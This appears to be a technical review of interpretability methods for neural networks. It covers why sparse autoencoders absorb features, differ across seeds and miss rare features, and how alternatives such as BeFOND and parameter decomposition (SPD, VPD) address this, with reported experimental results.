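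*A is for Absorption* (2024) found higher rates of absorption in SAEs with larger dictionaries and fewer active latents. Absorption could lead someone studying rare mechanisms to conclude from the latents that the network handles "lion" differently from all other words starting with L, when the difference is only in the SAE.

### Latents that contain other latents

To find out what larger dictionaries add, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some improved reconstruction, so they carried information the smaller SAE lacked. Others made it worse because they duplicated latents already there. Latents whose direction was unlike any in the smaller SAE tended to be the ones that helped.

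Some of the duplicates resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can learn six latents and use two for each object, such as "blue" and "square". A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for every combination, and use only one for each object. The sparsity penalty favours the nine latents, even though the network may handle colour and shape separately.

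They trained a second SAE on the directions in the first SAE's dictionary to split such combinations into their parts. A latent for Einstein decomposed into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. This suggests that many latents are not atomic, especially in larger dictionaries.

A latent that fires on very few inputs is weak evidence of a rare mechanism, because it may represent a rare combination of common features, each of which the network processes in its usual way.

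### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose tested whether retraining an SAE recovers the same latents. They trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random seed that set the starting weights. Each SAE had about 32,000 latents. They used an algorithm to pair the latents of one SAE with those of the other, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and decoder direction both matched those of the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

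Only 42% of the latents were shared. In an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each still had no match in any of the other eight.

Many unmatched latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE fired on short groups of characters inside longer words. Anyone who had trained only that other SAE would not have found the legal latent.

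The earlier *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), by contrast, reports training runs that were robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that previous studies used smaller dictionaries and the penalty-based design, which they also found more consistent than TopK.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the disagreement is less serious than it looks. In their experiments, the latents that reappeared across seeds carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The others had little individual effect and mostly responded to infrequent surface patterns. These unstable latents differed between SAEs but lay within the same few dimensions of activation space, so they may be different choices of axes for the same subspace.

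That is reassuring for common behaviour but less so for rare mechanisms, because a latent that rarely fires has a small average effect even if its effect is large on the inputs where it fires.

### Whether a unit has to be unique

One response to these failures is to train nested dictionaries, also called Matryoshka SAEs, in which a small dictionary sits inside a larger one and must reconstruct activations by itself. The small dictionary has no room for a "lion" latent, so its "starts with L" latent has to fire on "lion" too. This counteracts absorption while leaving room for specific latents in the larger dictionary, but it doesn't guarantee that two training runs will learn the same latents.

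Another response is to stop looking for a unique set of features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as a practical way to divide up activation space, not as a list of the features a model truly uses. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task.

This is a reasonable position if the latents pass the other tests. The addition latent changed the model's answer in the predicted way, and that result would stand even if another SAE had no such latent. But if a third of the latents in each dictionary appear in no other, failing to find a latent for some behaviour is poor evidence that the network lacks the behaviour. Counts of mechanisms are also unreliable, because they can change with the dictionary's size or the seed.

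Part of the disagreement is about what a feature is. Olah considers several definitions and finds none fully satisfactory. Defining a feature as a property that people can name excludes anything people don't understand, while defining it as any function of the input includes arbitrary mixtures such as "car or cat". Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation decomposes, and also suggests that they are the properties that would have their own neurons in a large enough network. Both definitions assume that the network has such units. Joshi and colleagues avoid this assumption by calling any subspace of the activations a feature and leaving its meaning to be determined by further evidence.

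### Features as atoms

Peng and colleagues defend the stronger view that a network's representations are built from one true set of features, which they call atoms. They assume that a network has M atoms, that every activation is a weighted sum of at most K of them, and that the weights vary freely. They prove from these assumptions that no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer than K latents per input. A dictionary with fewer than M entries would need at least 2K latents for some inputs.

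The theorem seems to conflict with the coloured-shapes example, where an SAE with nine combined latents needs only one active latent per object. The two make different assumptions about weights. One latent can describe every blue square if all of them are equally blue and equally square. But if the two strengths vary independently, a single direction can't reproduce them, so the SAE needs separate latents for "blue" and "square". How freely feature strengths vary in real networks is an empirical question.

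Peng and colleagues also prove that SAEs too small to hold every atom should learn the most common ones first, if researchers allow the right number of active latents. They tested three predictions on two large embedding models, the kind of model used in the "ab" and "ap" example:

- Many latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. About 70% of those in a 4,096-latent SAE had a match in each of five larger SAEs.
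- SAEs trained on different texts should share latents. Between 26% and 59% matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation.
- Very large SAEs should contain both general and specific latents. On three hierarchies, of letters, places and species, recovery was best in the two largest sizes.

The last prediction challenges the usual account of splitting. Suppose a model represents "pet", "dog" and "cat". With room for one latent, an SAE learns a general pet latent. With room for two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and the general latent disappears. With room for three, it can learn each one separately. The letter "a" followed this pattern. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents, one latent again fired on at least 93% of inputs with each of the four beginnings. The dip at intermediate dictionary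 sizes disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use more latents per input, so the tight limit may have been its main cause.

These results are closer to Paulo and Belrose's than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Peng and colleagues found match rates of 26% to 59%, and Paulo and Belrose found 30% and 42%, both using a threshold of 0.7. Peng and colleagues emphasise that the match rate is much lower for principal components, while Paulo and Belrose emphasise that the learned features are far from a complete list.

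One finding fits the atomic theory poorly. Paulo and Belrose saw less agreement between seeds when they made dictionaries larger or allowed more active latents, though both changes should help an SAE find atoms. One possible explanation is that larger dictionaries add rare atoms, which the theory doesn't guarantee an SAE will recover. The theory also still needs testing on the residual streams of models that generate text, which Peng and colleagues name as a natural next step.

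Hu and colleagues define atoms differently, as units that must reproduce the activations, occur a few at a time, and be nearly perpendicular under a measure of angle adapted to the model's geometry. They predict that an SAE will find such atoms only if its dictionary is large enough for the amount of data. With large enough dictionaries, they report an R² of 99.9% and a stability score of 99.8% across three language models. The stability score was 0.5% for neurons and 68.2% for ordinary learned features. This score measures whether atoms and their combinations can be told apart, so it doesn't show that a second training run would find the same atoms.

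### Units made of roles and fillers

A list of active features can leave out how the parts of an input fit together. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by adding one direction for each word, "dogs chase cats" would produce the same sum. An SAE could avoid this with separate latents for "cats as subject" and "cats as object", but it would need one for every combination of word and role.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose a unit with two parts. A filler is an element, such as "cats", and a role is its position, such as "subject". Each has its own vector. The network's representation is then

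E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, a table in which every number in the filler's vector is multiplied by every number in the role's vector. The formula adds the tables for all the pairs, and W and b convert the result to the network's coordinates. For example, suppose the letters A and C are the numbers 1 and 3, and the roles "first" and "second" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then CA becomes (3, 1) and AC becomes (1, 3), whereas adding the letters without their roles would give 4 for both.

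The role-filler scheme can require far fewer units than a dictionary of pairs. For lists of up to five words drawn from 300 nouns, the dictionary would need 1,500 entries, while the role-filler scheme needs only 305 vectors and one shared transformation.

To test the idea, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to a network's activations, replaced the activations with the formula's output, and checked whether the rest of the network still gave the right answer. They trained ten recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, to reverse lists of letters. When the roles recorded each letter's position from both ends, each network still gave the right answer at least 99.98% of the time. Modified transformers trained on the same task averaged 97.3%. The replacement worked poorly when every letter had the same role, but not in networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where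 the original order is irrelevant.

They found similar structure in seven large language models. In one intervention, they edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object, and the model then behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

The two theories make different predictions about combinations that are missing from the researcher's data. If the training data contain no examples of "scientist" as a subject, training gives an SAE no incentive to learn a latent for that combination. The role-filler formula predicts the representation from the word and the role, each learned from other sentences. McCoy and colleagues trained their approximation without any sentence in which "scientist" was the subject, and the approximation still worked on such sentences.

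The researcher has to propose the roles in advance, which limits the method's use in searching for unknown computations. Success also shows only that the proposed roles are sufficient. For example, roles that specify each item's position from both ends of a list can perfectly describe a network that tracks position only from the left.

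## How feature dictionaries miss rare features

A sparse autoencoder learns features from examples, so it is more likely to miss rare features, even if the network represents them clearly. A latent for a rare feature lowers the average loss very little, so a dictionary of limited size learns common features instead. Training also adjusts such a latent slowly, because few tokens contribute to its gradient.

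### What a latent is worth

Suppose a feature adds a vector of length s to the activation wherever it is present, and no other latent points in a similar direction. Without a latent for the feature, the SAE makes a squared error of s² on each of those tokens. A latent with a direction of length 1 can remove most of that error, but the sparsity penalty costs λ for each unit of activation. The best compromise is an activation of s − λ/2, which lowers the loss on that token by (s − λ/2)². If the feature is present on a fraction p of all tokens, the saving in the average loss is

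saving = p · (s − λ/2)²

A latent reduces reconstruction error and incurs the sparsity penalty only when it fires, so the penalty doesn't specifically disfavor rare features. With unlimited dictionary entries and training, an SAE could lower its loss by adding a latent for every feature stronger than λ/2, however rare. Rarity matters when the dictionary has a fixed number of entries, too few for every feature.

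Suppose a common feature is present on 1 token in 100 and a rare one on 1 in 1,000,000. If each latent saves 1 unit of loss whenever it fires, the average savings per token are 0.01 and 0.000001. Savings grow with the square of s − λ/2, so the rare feature would need that value to be 100 times as large to match the common feature's average savings.

A small refinement to a common feature can reduce the average loss more than adding a latent for a rare feature. If splitting the common feature's latent in two lowers the loss by a further 0.01 on each token where the feature is present, the average saving is 0.0001, or 100 times the saving from the rare feature. This may help explain why a larger dictionary can contain eleven latents for San Francisco but none for many rarer things.

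Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, observed this competition in artificial data. They created 800 features in ten equal groups, made the most common group ten times as frequent as the rarest, and trained SAEs with only 80 latents. The number of latents that matched a group's features grew with roughly the 1.4th power of the group's frequency. By that formula, the most common group gets about 38 of the 80 latents and the rarest gets one or two, compared with about 27 and 3 if the shares were proportional to frequency.

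### Slow learning and dead latents

Each training step changes an SAE's weights using the average gradient over a batch of tokens. Tokens without a feature add nothing to the gradient for its latent's direction, so the average is proportional to p, the fraction of tokens that have the feature. If the latent already fires on the right tokens, plain gradient descent shrinks the error in its direction as e^(−ηpt), where η is the step size and t is the number of steps. With η = 0.1, halving the error takes about 700 steps for a feature found on 1 in 100 tokens and about 7 million for one found on 1 in a million.

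A batch of 4,096 tokens contains the common feature about 41 times on average, but only about one batch in 244 contains the rare feature. In 50 million tokens, the common feature occurs about 500,000 times and the rare feature about 50 times.

Many researchers train SAEs with Adam, an optimiser that partly compensates for rarity by dividing each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified case in which the SAE already detects where each feature is present and Adam's rescaling stays fixed. In that case, the ratio between the fastest and slowest learning speeds is still at least the square root of the ratio between the features' frequencies. The rarer of the two features above would therefore be learned at least 100 times more slowly,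 instead of 10,000 times.

Some latents, which researchers call dead, stop learning. If a latent's encoder gives a negative total on every token, its activation is always zero, and a small change to its weights doesn't affect the loss. The gradient is therefore also zero, so the latent stays inactive.

Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in their 1-million-latent dictionary, 35% in the 4-million one and 65% in the 34-million one. The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones, roughly 11.7 million against 1.03 million. A few of the "dead" latents may just be very rare, since a latent that fires on average once in 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of not firing in a sample that size.

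Several methods can revive dead latents. Resampling resets a dead latent toward something the SAE currently reconstructs badly, then resumes training it. MinFire reserves a place in every batch for each latent's strongest positive activation, so latents that would otherwise not be selected still receive a gradient. Either method can improve a rare feature's chance of getting a latent, but neither makes the feature occur more often.

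### Which concepts get a latent

Templeton and colleagues estimated how often the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods occur in text like the SAEs' training data, then checked whether each of three dictionaries had a latent for each name. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. In all three, a concept became more likely than not to have its own latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. That is around one token in a million for the smallest dictionary and one in 12 million for the largest. If the pattern continues, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

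A model can have a concept even when the dictionary has no latent for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. An SAE can still partly reconstruct a missing borough from broader latents, such as ones for London and for place names. A researcher who traced a computation through those latents would see only familiar features and might not notice that anything was missing.

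The test used concepts that people can name and count. A rare mechanism may have no name, and then its frequency in the training data is unknown. The frequency rule can suggest how large a dictionary must be to capture a known concept, but it can't show that the search for unknown ones is complete.

The reconstruction error contains whatever a dictionary fails to capture. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of this error. They also found that larger SAEs mostly had high reconstruction error on the same text as smaller ones. The error therefore probably doesn't consist only of rare features that the next larger dictionary would capture.

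The size of the error is also a poor guide to how many rare features are missing. Suppose a feature is present on one token in a million and accounts for half of the variance in the activation on those tokens. It then accounts for about 0.00005% of the variance overall, so an SAE that explained 99.9% of the variance could lack some 2,000 such features.

### Larger and narrower dictionaries

The most direct remedy is a larger dictionary, but training one takes more compute, in proportion to the number of latents times the number of training steps. A billion latents would be about 30 times as many as in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, even if none were dead. Their scaling analysis also suggests increasing the number of training steps with the number of latents, so compute would rise more than 30-fold.

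Extra entries may also go to further variants of common concepts. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by adding a penalty on latents that point in similar directions and fire in the same batch of text. The penalty is lower when one latent consistently represents a concept than when two latents split it. Part of the penalty also pushes similar latents apart. This push depends on how strongly the latents fire, so it is weaker for rare latents that are still developing.

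Jin and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. Their method reduced both splitting and absorption without worsening reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs reduced both further, but their reconstruction was worse. Less splitting frees latents for other features, but training may not use them for rare ones.

More latents can also make a dictionary look better than it is. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and matched the latents to human-labelled attributes, such as the pattern on a bird's belly. They then made pairs of images differing in one attribute and checked whether the matched latents switched on or off as expected. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the changes, and moderate sizes gave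 the best balance. Some of the improvement in matching was due to chance, because a larger dictionary offers more latents to choose from. To correct for this, the team subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. They tested labelled visual attributes, so their results don't show how dictionary size affects rare features in language models.

Another remedy is to make the feature less rare in the training data. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) proposed training SAEs on text from a chosen subdomain. Suppose the one-in-a-million feature occurs only in medical text, which makes up 0.1% of the data. If an SAE is trained only on medical text, the feature is present on one token in 1,000. Its latent then reduces the average loss by 1,000 times as much and receives an average gradient 1,000 times as large.

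Training a subdomain SAE requires guessing which subject a rare feature occurs in. An SAE trained on medical text may miss a feature that occurs mostly in legal text. If the feature is spread evenly across all subjects, restricting the training data to one of them doesn't make it more common. Subdomain SAEs are therefore more useful for investigating something unusual that a researcher already suspects in a particular kind of text than for finding a mechanism nobody expects.

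### Dividing out the frequency

Vafaii and colleagues address slow learning directly with BeFOND, which replaces both the SAE's encoder and its dictionary training. BeFOND treats each latent as either on or off. For each activation, it starts by giving each latent a low probability of being on, then revises these probabilities over several rounds. If some latents already account for part of the activation, BeFOND lowers the probability that others pointing in similar directions are on.

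Vafaii and colleagues compare this to explaining a wet lawn. Rain or a sprinkler could have wet it. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, even though the lawn itself hasn't changed. They prove that when features overlap, an encoder that computes each latent from a single weighted sum generally can't get these probabilities exactly right. Many common SAE designs use such an encoder.

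BeFOND trains the dictionary with a natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the model's predicted distribution of activations rather than how far it moves the weights. For an isolated feature, this means dividing the ordinary gradient by p.

The theorem behind this update applies to one batch at a time and assumes that the latents BeFOND treats as active stay fixed. Plain gradient descent closes the gap between the current dictionary and the best one for that batch faster in some directions than in others. If the most common latent is 10,000 times as frequent as the rarest, the slowest direction takes at least 10,000 times as long as the fastest. The natural gradient closes the gap at the same rate in every direction.

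The update divides by BeFOND's estimates of which latents fire and which fire together, so the rates are only approximately equal if those estimates match the batch only approximately. Holding the active latents fixed is also a strong assumption for a rare feature, because early in training BeFOND may not yet detect the feature when it occurs. A batch without the feature contains no information about its direction, whatever the update divides by. If only one batch in 244 contains the feature, BeFOND can learn more from that batch but nothing about the feature from the other 243.

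Vafaii and colleagues compared BeFOND with older methods on artificial activations with 768 dimensions and 16,384 known features, using one latent per feature. They used the F1 score to measure how well each method detected the rarest quarter of the features. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed occurrences and false alarms. They also tried three of the older methods with improved training recipes that included ways to keep latents from becoming permanently inactive.

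| Method | F1 on rare features | Dead latents | F1 with improved training |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 0.19 | 8,092 | 0.73 |
| BatchTopK (a shared limit on activations per batch) | 0.30 | 1,672 | 0.59 |
| Matryoshka (nested dictionaries) | 0.41 | 5,159 | 0.85 |
| Standard SAE with a sparsity penalty | 0.52 | 149 | – |
| Mean-field (repeated inference, trained with Adam) | 0.73 | 570 | – |
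| Matching pursuit (picks latents one at a time) | 0.82 | 2 | – |
| BeFOND | 0.95 | 0.3 | – |

The first three columns show averages over three training runs, while the improved scores come from one run each. BeFOND did best, but better training raised JumpReLU's score from 0.19 to 0.73, so much of JumpReLU's original deficit came from how it was trained. Matching pursuit had almost no dead latents but still scored well below BeFOND, so preventing dead latents isn't enough to match BeFOND's score.

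In a separate experiment that tests the update more directly, Vafaii and colleagues kept BeFOND's inference method but trained the dictionary with ordinary gradients. After 100,000 steps, this version detected rare features less well than full BeFOND did after 1,000. They tuned the two versions separately, so some of the difference may come from the settings.

The "rare" features in these tests were much more common than one in a million. Even the least frequent appeared in 1 activation in 2,000, so BeFOND trained on about 90,000 examples of it. A one-in-a-million feature would occur only about 50 times in the 50 million tokens Vafaii and colleagues used for their experiments on Gemma-2-2B.

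BeFOND was compared with other methods on two benchmarks, using Gemma. The first measures how accurately a single latent identifies a concept, averaged over 113 tasks. With 524,288 latents, BeFOND was 78.9% accurate, compared with 77.4% for the best other method trained on the same amount of text. When five latents could be used per concept, the difference shrank to 0.3 percentage points. The second benchmark, RAVEL, tests whether changing latents can alter one attribute of an entity, such as a city's continent, without changing the others. BeFOND scored 0.83 and the best other method scored 0.75.

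BeFOND also gained more from larger dictionaries. From 16,384 to 524,288 latents, its single-latent accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points, while two standard methods gained about 0.6. It outperformed SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection, that were trained on 160 times as many tokens. But neither benchmark score separates rare concepts from common ones, and the improvement could come from better handling of overlapping features. The Gemma results therefore show that BeFOND's latents are useful on a real model, though the evidence that it finds more rare features comes from artificial data. BeFOND also takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK on the same data.

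### Rare latents across training runs

If an SAE has barely enough examples to learn a feature, a different random start may lead to a different latent, or to none. Song and colleagues measured this on Pythia-160M. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on 500 million tokens, repeated each training run with different seeds, and paired the latents across runs. For TopK SAEs, the average cosine similarity was about 0.80, but it varied with how often the latents fired:

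| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

A latent that fires on one token in a million belongs in the top row, where the similarity was lowest. Paired latents with low similarity usually differed in meaning too. A language model rated how alike the explanations of paired latents were on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a similarity between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, while more similar pairs averaged 8.3.

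These figures probably overstate how reproducible SAE features are. Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the most consistent latents. More importantly, the table includes only features that received a latent. A rare feature missing from every run doesn't lower the average, so the reproducibility of rare features as a whole could be much lower than 0.51. Only 127 latents, fewer than 1% of the dictionary, fired as rarely as those in the top row.

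Runs can differ because an SAE has too few latents or because it has more than it needs. In artificial data with 800 equally common features, SAEs with only 80 latents had an average similarity of 0.60 between runs. With 160 latents for 80 features, the learned directions matched the true ones well, at 0.95, but the similarity between runs was still only 0.77, because several latents were good matches for the same feature and different runs settled on different ones. Song and colleagues attribute the inconsistency of rare latents mainly to having too few latents, since common features take up a disproportionate share of the dictionary.

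A researcher looking for rare features could train several SAEs and combine their latents. If different runs find different rare features, the combined set should contain more of them than any single dictionary. It will also contain more accidental latents, and checking which latents recur across runs is a poor way to distinguish these from real features that are hard to learn.

### Checking a rare latent

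Even if training produces a latent for a one-in-a-million feature, the researcher still has to find out what it represents, usually by reading text on which it fires. In Jin and colleagues' evaluation, a language model writes each explanation from 15 examples drawn from 2 million tokens of text. A one-in-a-million latent would fire on about two of those tokens, and finding 15 firings would take about 15 million tokens.

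When a latent has only two known examples, many explanations fit them. If both are Roman numerals in old legal documents, the latent could represent Roman numerals, dates, section headings, legal citations or a particular style of printing. Using one example to write the explanation leaves only one to test it on, and if both come from the same document, they may be alike in almost every way. Running the model on more text helps, but the amount of text needed grows in proportion to the feature's rarity.

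The researcher can also write new examples, such as Roman numerals in a recipe and ordinary numbers in a legal document, to help separate two of the explanations. Forcing the latent on during ordinary text would show whether it affects the output, again without more natural examples. But if the latent also fires on a kind of text the researcher hasn't thought of, neither test is likely to reveal it.

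## Splitting the weights into components

A feature dictionary can lack a latent for a rare feature, but the weights that process the feature are still in the network. A method that has to account for all the weights can't leave them out in the same way, so some researchers look for units in the weights themselves. A more general reason is that the weights carry out the computation that produces the activations. A list of active features describes what the network represents on one input, but not how the next layer will use it.

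Transcoders are one attempt to capture the computation. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its latents stand in for the MLP's computation. A per-layer transcoder replaces one MLP, while the latents of a cross-layer transcoder can also write to later layers. Both are newly trained networks, usually much wider than the MLP, and may compute the same outputs in a different way. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this makes it hard to plan precise edits to the original weights or to predict how the original network will behave on unfamiliar inputs. They divide up the original weights instead.

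### Four requirements

All of a network's weights together form one long list of numbers, which is a vector in weight space. Parameter decomposition splits this vector into a sum of other vectors, called parameter components. Infinitely many sums give the right total, so Bushnaq and colleagues impose four requirements:

1. The components add up to the network's weights.
2. The network needs as few of them as possible on any single input.
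3. Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output almost unchanged.
4. Each component is as simple as possible.

Without the fourth requirement, the whole network could count as one component. The second requirement assumes that different parts of the network do different things on different inputs. If every part contributed equally to every output, no decomposition would help.

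### A layer with two mechanisms

Suppose a layer turns two numbers into two others using a table of four weights, W, and receives only two kinds of input, a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1). The layer's weights are the sum of two simpler tables, A and B:

| | First row | Second row | Output for a | Output for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | (2, 2) | (4, −4) |
| A | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
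| B | 2, −2 | −2, 2 | (0, 0) | (4, −4) |

Input a needs only A, and input b needs only B. Removing any amount of the unneeded table doesn't change the output. A researcher who studied single weights would miss this, because setting any one of W's four weights to zero changes the output for both inputs, which makes the layer seem to use all four every time. Splitting W into its two columns would also give parts that add up to W, but both inputs would need both parts.

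The third requirement rules out a less obvious mistake. Suppose a researcher replaces A with three components that add up to A: A, a second copy of A, and −A. The researcher then claims that half of the a inputs need the first copy, the other half need the second, and no input needs −A. Each input gives the right output when run with only the component it supposedly needs, so the researcher seems to have found two specialised mechanisms, although the layer has only one. Removing −A while leaving both copies on reveals the mistake, because the output doubles to (4, 4).

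### How VPD finds the components

Bushnaq and colleagues call their method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. Storing each component as a complete set of weights would take as much memory as the network itself, so VPD builds components from smaller pieces called subcomponents. Each subcomponent belongs to one weight matrix and consists of two vectors, a read direction v and a write direction u. It measures how much of v is in the incoming activation and outputs u multiplied by that amount. A weight matrix is then approximately a sum of such pieces:

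W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, like A and B in the example, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. The sum can contain more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so VPD can separate mechanisms that operate on features in superposition. Any difference between the sum and the original matrix goes into a remainder. VPD always treats the remainder as unneeded, and the training loss includes a penalty that keeps it small.

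A separate network, trained alongside the subcomponents, predicts which subcomponents are needed for each token. It reads the activations entering every weight matrix and gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 (can be removed) and 1 (must be kept). The loss penalises every importance above 0.

VPD tests these predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask:

m = g + (1 − g) · r

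Here r can be any number from 0 to 1. The mask is always 1 when g is 1, but equals r when g is 0, so the subcomponent may then be on, off or anywhere between. VPD runs the network with the masked weights and measures how much its output probabilities change, using the KL divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical to the original ones. It does this once with random values of r and once with adversarial values, which an optimiser adjusts to make the divergence as large as possible.

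Random masks can miss errors that usually cancel. Suppose 100 supposedly unneeded subcomponents each move a score by one point, 50 up and 50 down. Under random masks, the net change is typically about 3 points. Adversarial masks would keep the 50 that raise the score and remove the 50 that lower it, changing the score by 50 points.

The same example shows why adversarial masks can be too strict. When a network stores many mechanisms in superposition, the inactive ones add small amounts of noise that mostly cancel, and masks tailored to one input could turn this noise into a large error. Bushnaq and colleagues want to penalise only flaws that affect many inputs, so in evaluation they use the same adversarial values of r for a whole batch of text. In training, they save compute by carrying the values over from one batch to the next and adjusting them slightly.

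Rank-one pieces are not always simple enough. Two unrelated mechanisms that write in the same direction can add up to a single rank-one matrix, and the penalty on importance gives no reason to separate them, because one subcomponent needed on 1,000 tokens costs the same as two needed on 500 each. VPD therefore adds a penalty on frequency. For each subcomponent, this is roughly

s · log₂(1 + s)

where s is the number of tokens in the batch that need it. One subcomponent needed on 1,000 tokens costs about 9,970, and two needed on 500 each cost about 8,970 together, so training now favours the split. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula mainly by experiment. They also give a theoretical argument for it: errors in a frequently used subcomponent affect more outputs, so describing it adequately takes more digits.

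The last step groups subcomponents into full components. A mechanism may span several matrices, or need more than one subcomponent in the same matrix. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, show this in a toy transformer that copies a token from earlier in a sequence. An earlier version of the method found one subcomponent in each of five matrices but 11 in the matrix that carries the token's identity, probably because a single direction can't distinguish 128 possible tokens. VPD's clustering algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges groups to reduce the total cost

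Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α · rᵢ)

Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is how often the network needs group i, and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it. Merging subcomponents that the network usually needs together shortens the list of groups for each input, but merging unrelated ones means that every use of the group includes pieces the input doesn't need. The setting α controls the balance between these two effects. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups in their own analysis because most subcomponents made sense individually.

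### Earlier versions and a gradient-based relative

VPD is the third version of this approach. The first, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), from early 2025, gave every component a full set of weights and kept the k components with the highest gradient-based attribution scores on each input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three problems with APD: it used too much memory, it required a good guess at k, and it relied on gradients, which are often poor estimates of what removing a component would do. The paper's own method, SPD, introduced rank-one subcomponents, learned importances and random masks, and it recovered the known mechanisms in several toy networks. VPD added the adversarial masks and the frequency penalty after SPD's random masks proved too weak for language models.

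Local loss landscape decomposition, also from 2025, uses gradients to look for directions in weight space, only a few of which are active on each input. For each example, it measures how a small change in each weight would affect the output, then reconstructs these gradients from a few shared directions. Christensen and Smith point out that it reconstructs the gradients instead of the weights. Its directions therefore describe which changes to the weights would matter on an input, while VPD's components describe which existing weights are needed for that input. It also allows directions of higher rank, whereas VPD has to build such structures by clustering.

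### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model they had trained on the Pile, a varied collection of text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Only 9,972 of these were alive after training, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. On average, processing a token required 205 of the live subcomponents, or about 2%.

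To test the decomposition, they ran the model with different sets of subcomponents and without the remainder. They then used the original model's training record to find how much of its training it had completed when it first reached each prediction loss.

| Subcomponents left on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones in full, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
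| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The subcomponents together nearly reproduce the model, but running only the ones marked as needed for each token reduces performance to roughly what it was an eighth of the way through training. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite 10% for a sparse autoencoder that replaced a single layer of GPT-4, though the measure depends on how efficiently each model was trained.

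They also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. VPD increased the loss less for a given number of active units, under all three ways of counting them. The comparison was unequal because VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on each layer's output separately. When they trained transcoders on the final output too, the best ones beat VPD under the conditions those transcoders were trained for. One type raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

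That advantage disappeared when the inputs changed. Transcoders trained on activations from the original model raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when they received activations containing errors from earlier transcoders. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every condition. The transcoders had apparently learned to produce the right output in one setting without learning what each MLP computes.

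To compare interpretability, Bushnaq and colleagues asked a language model to pick out the one text example that did not activate a unit from among several that did. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, but only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

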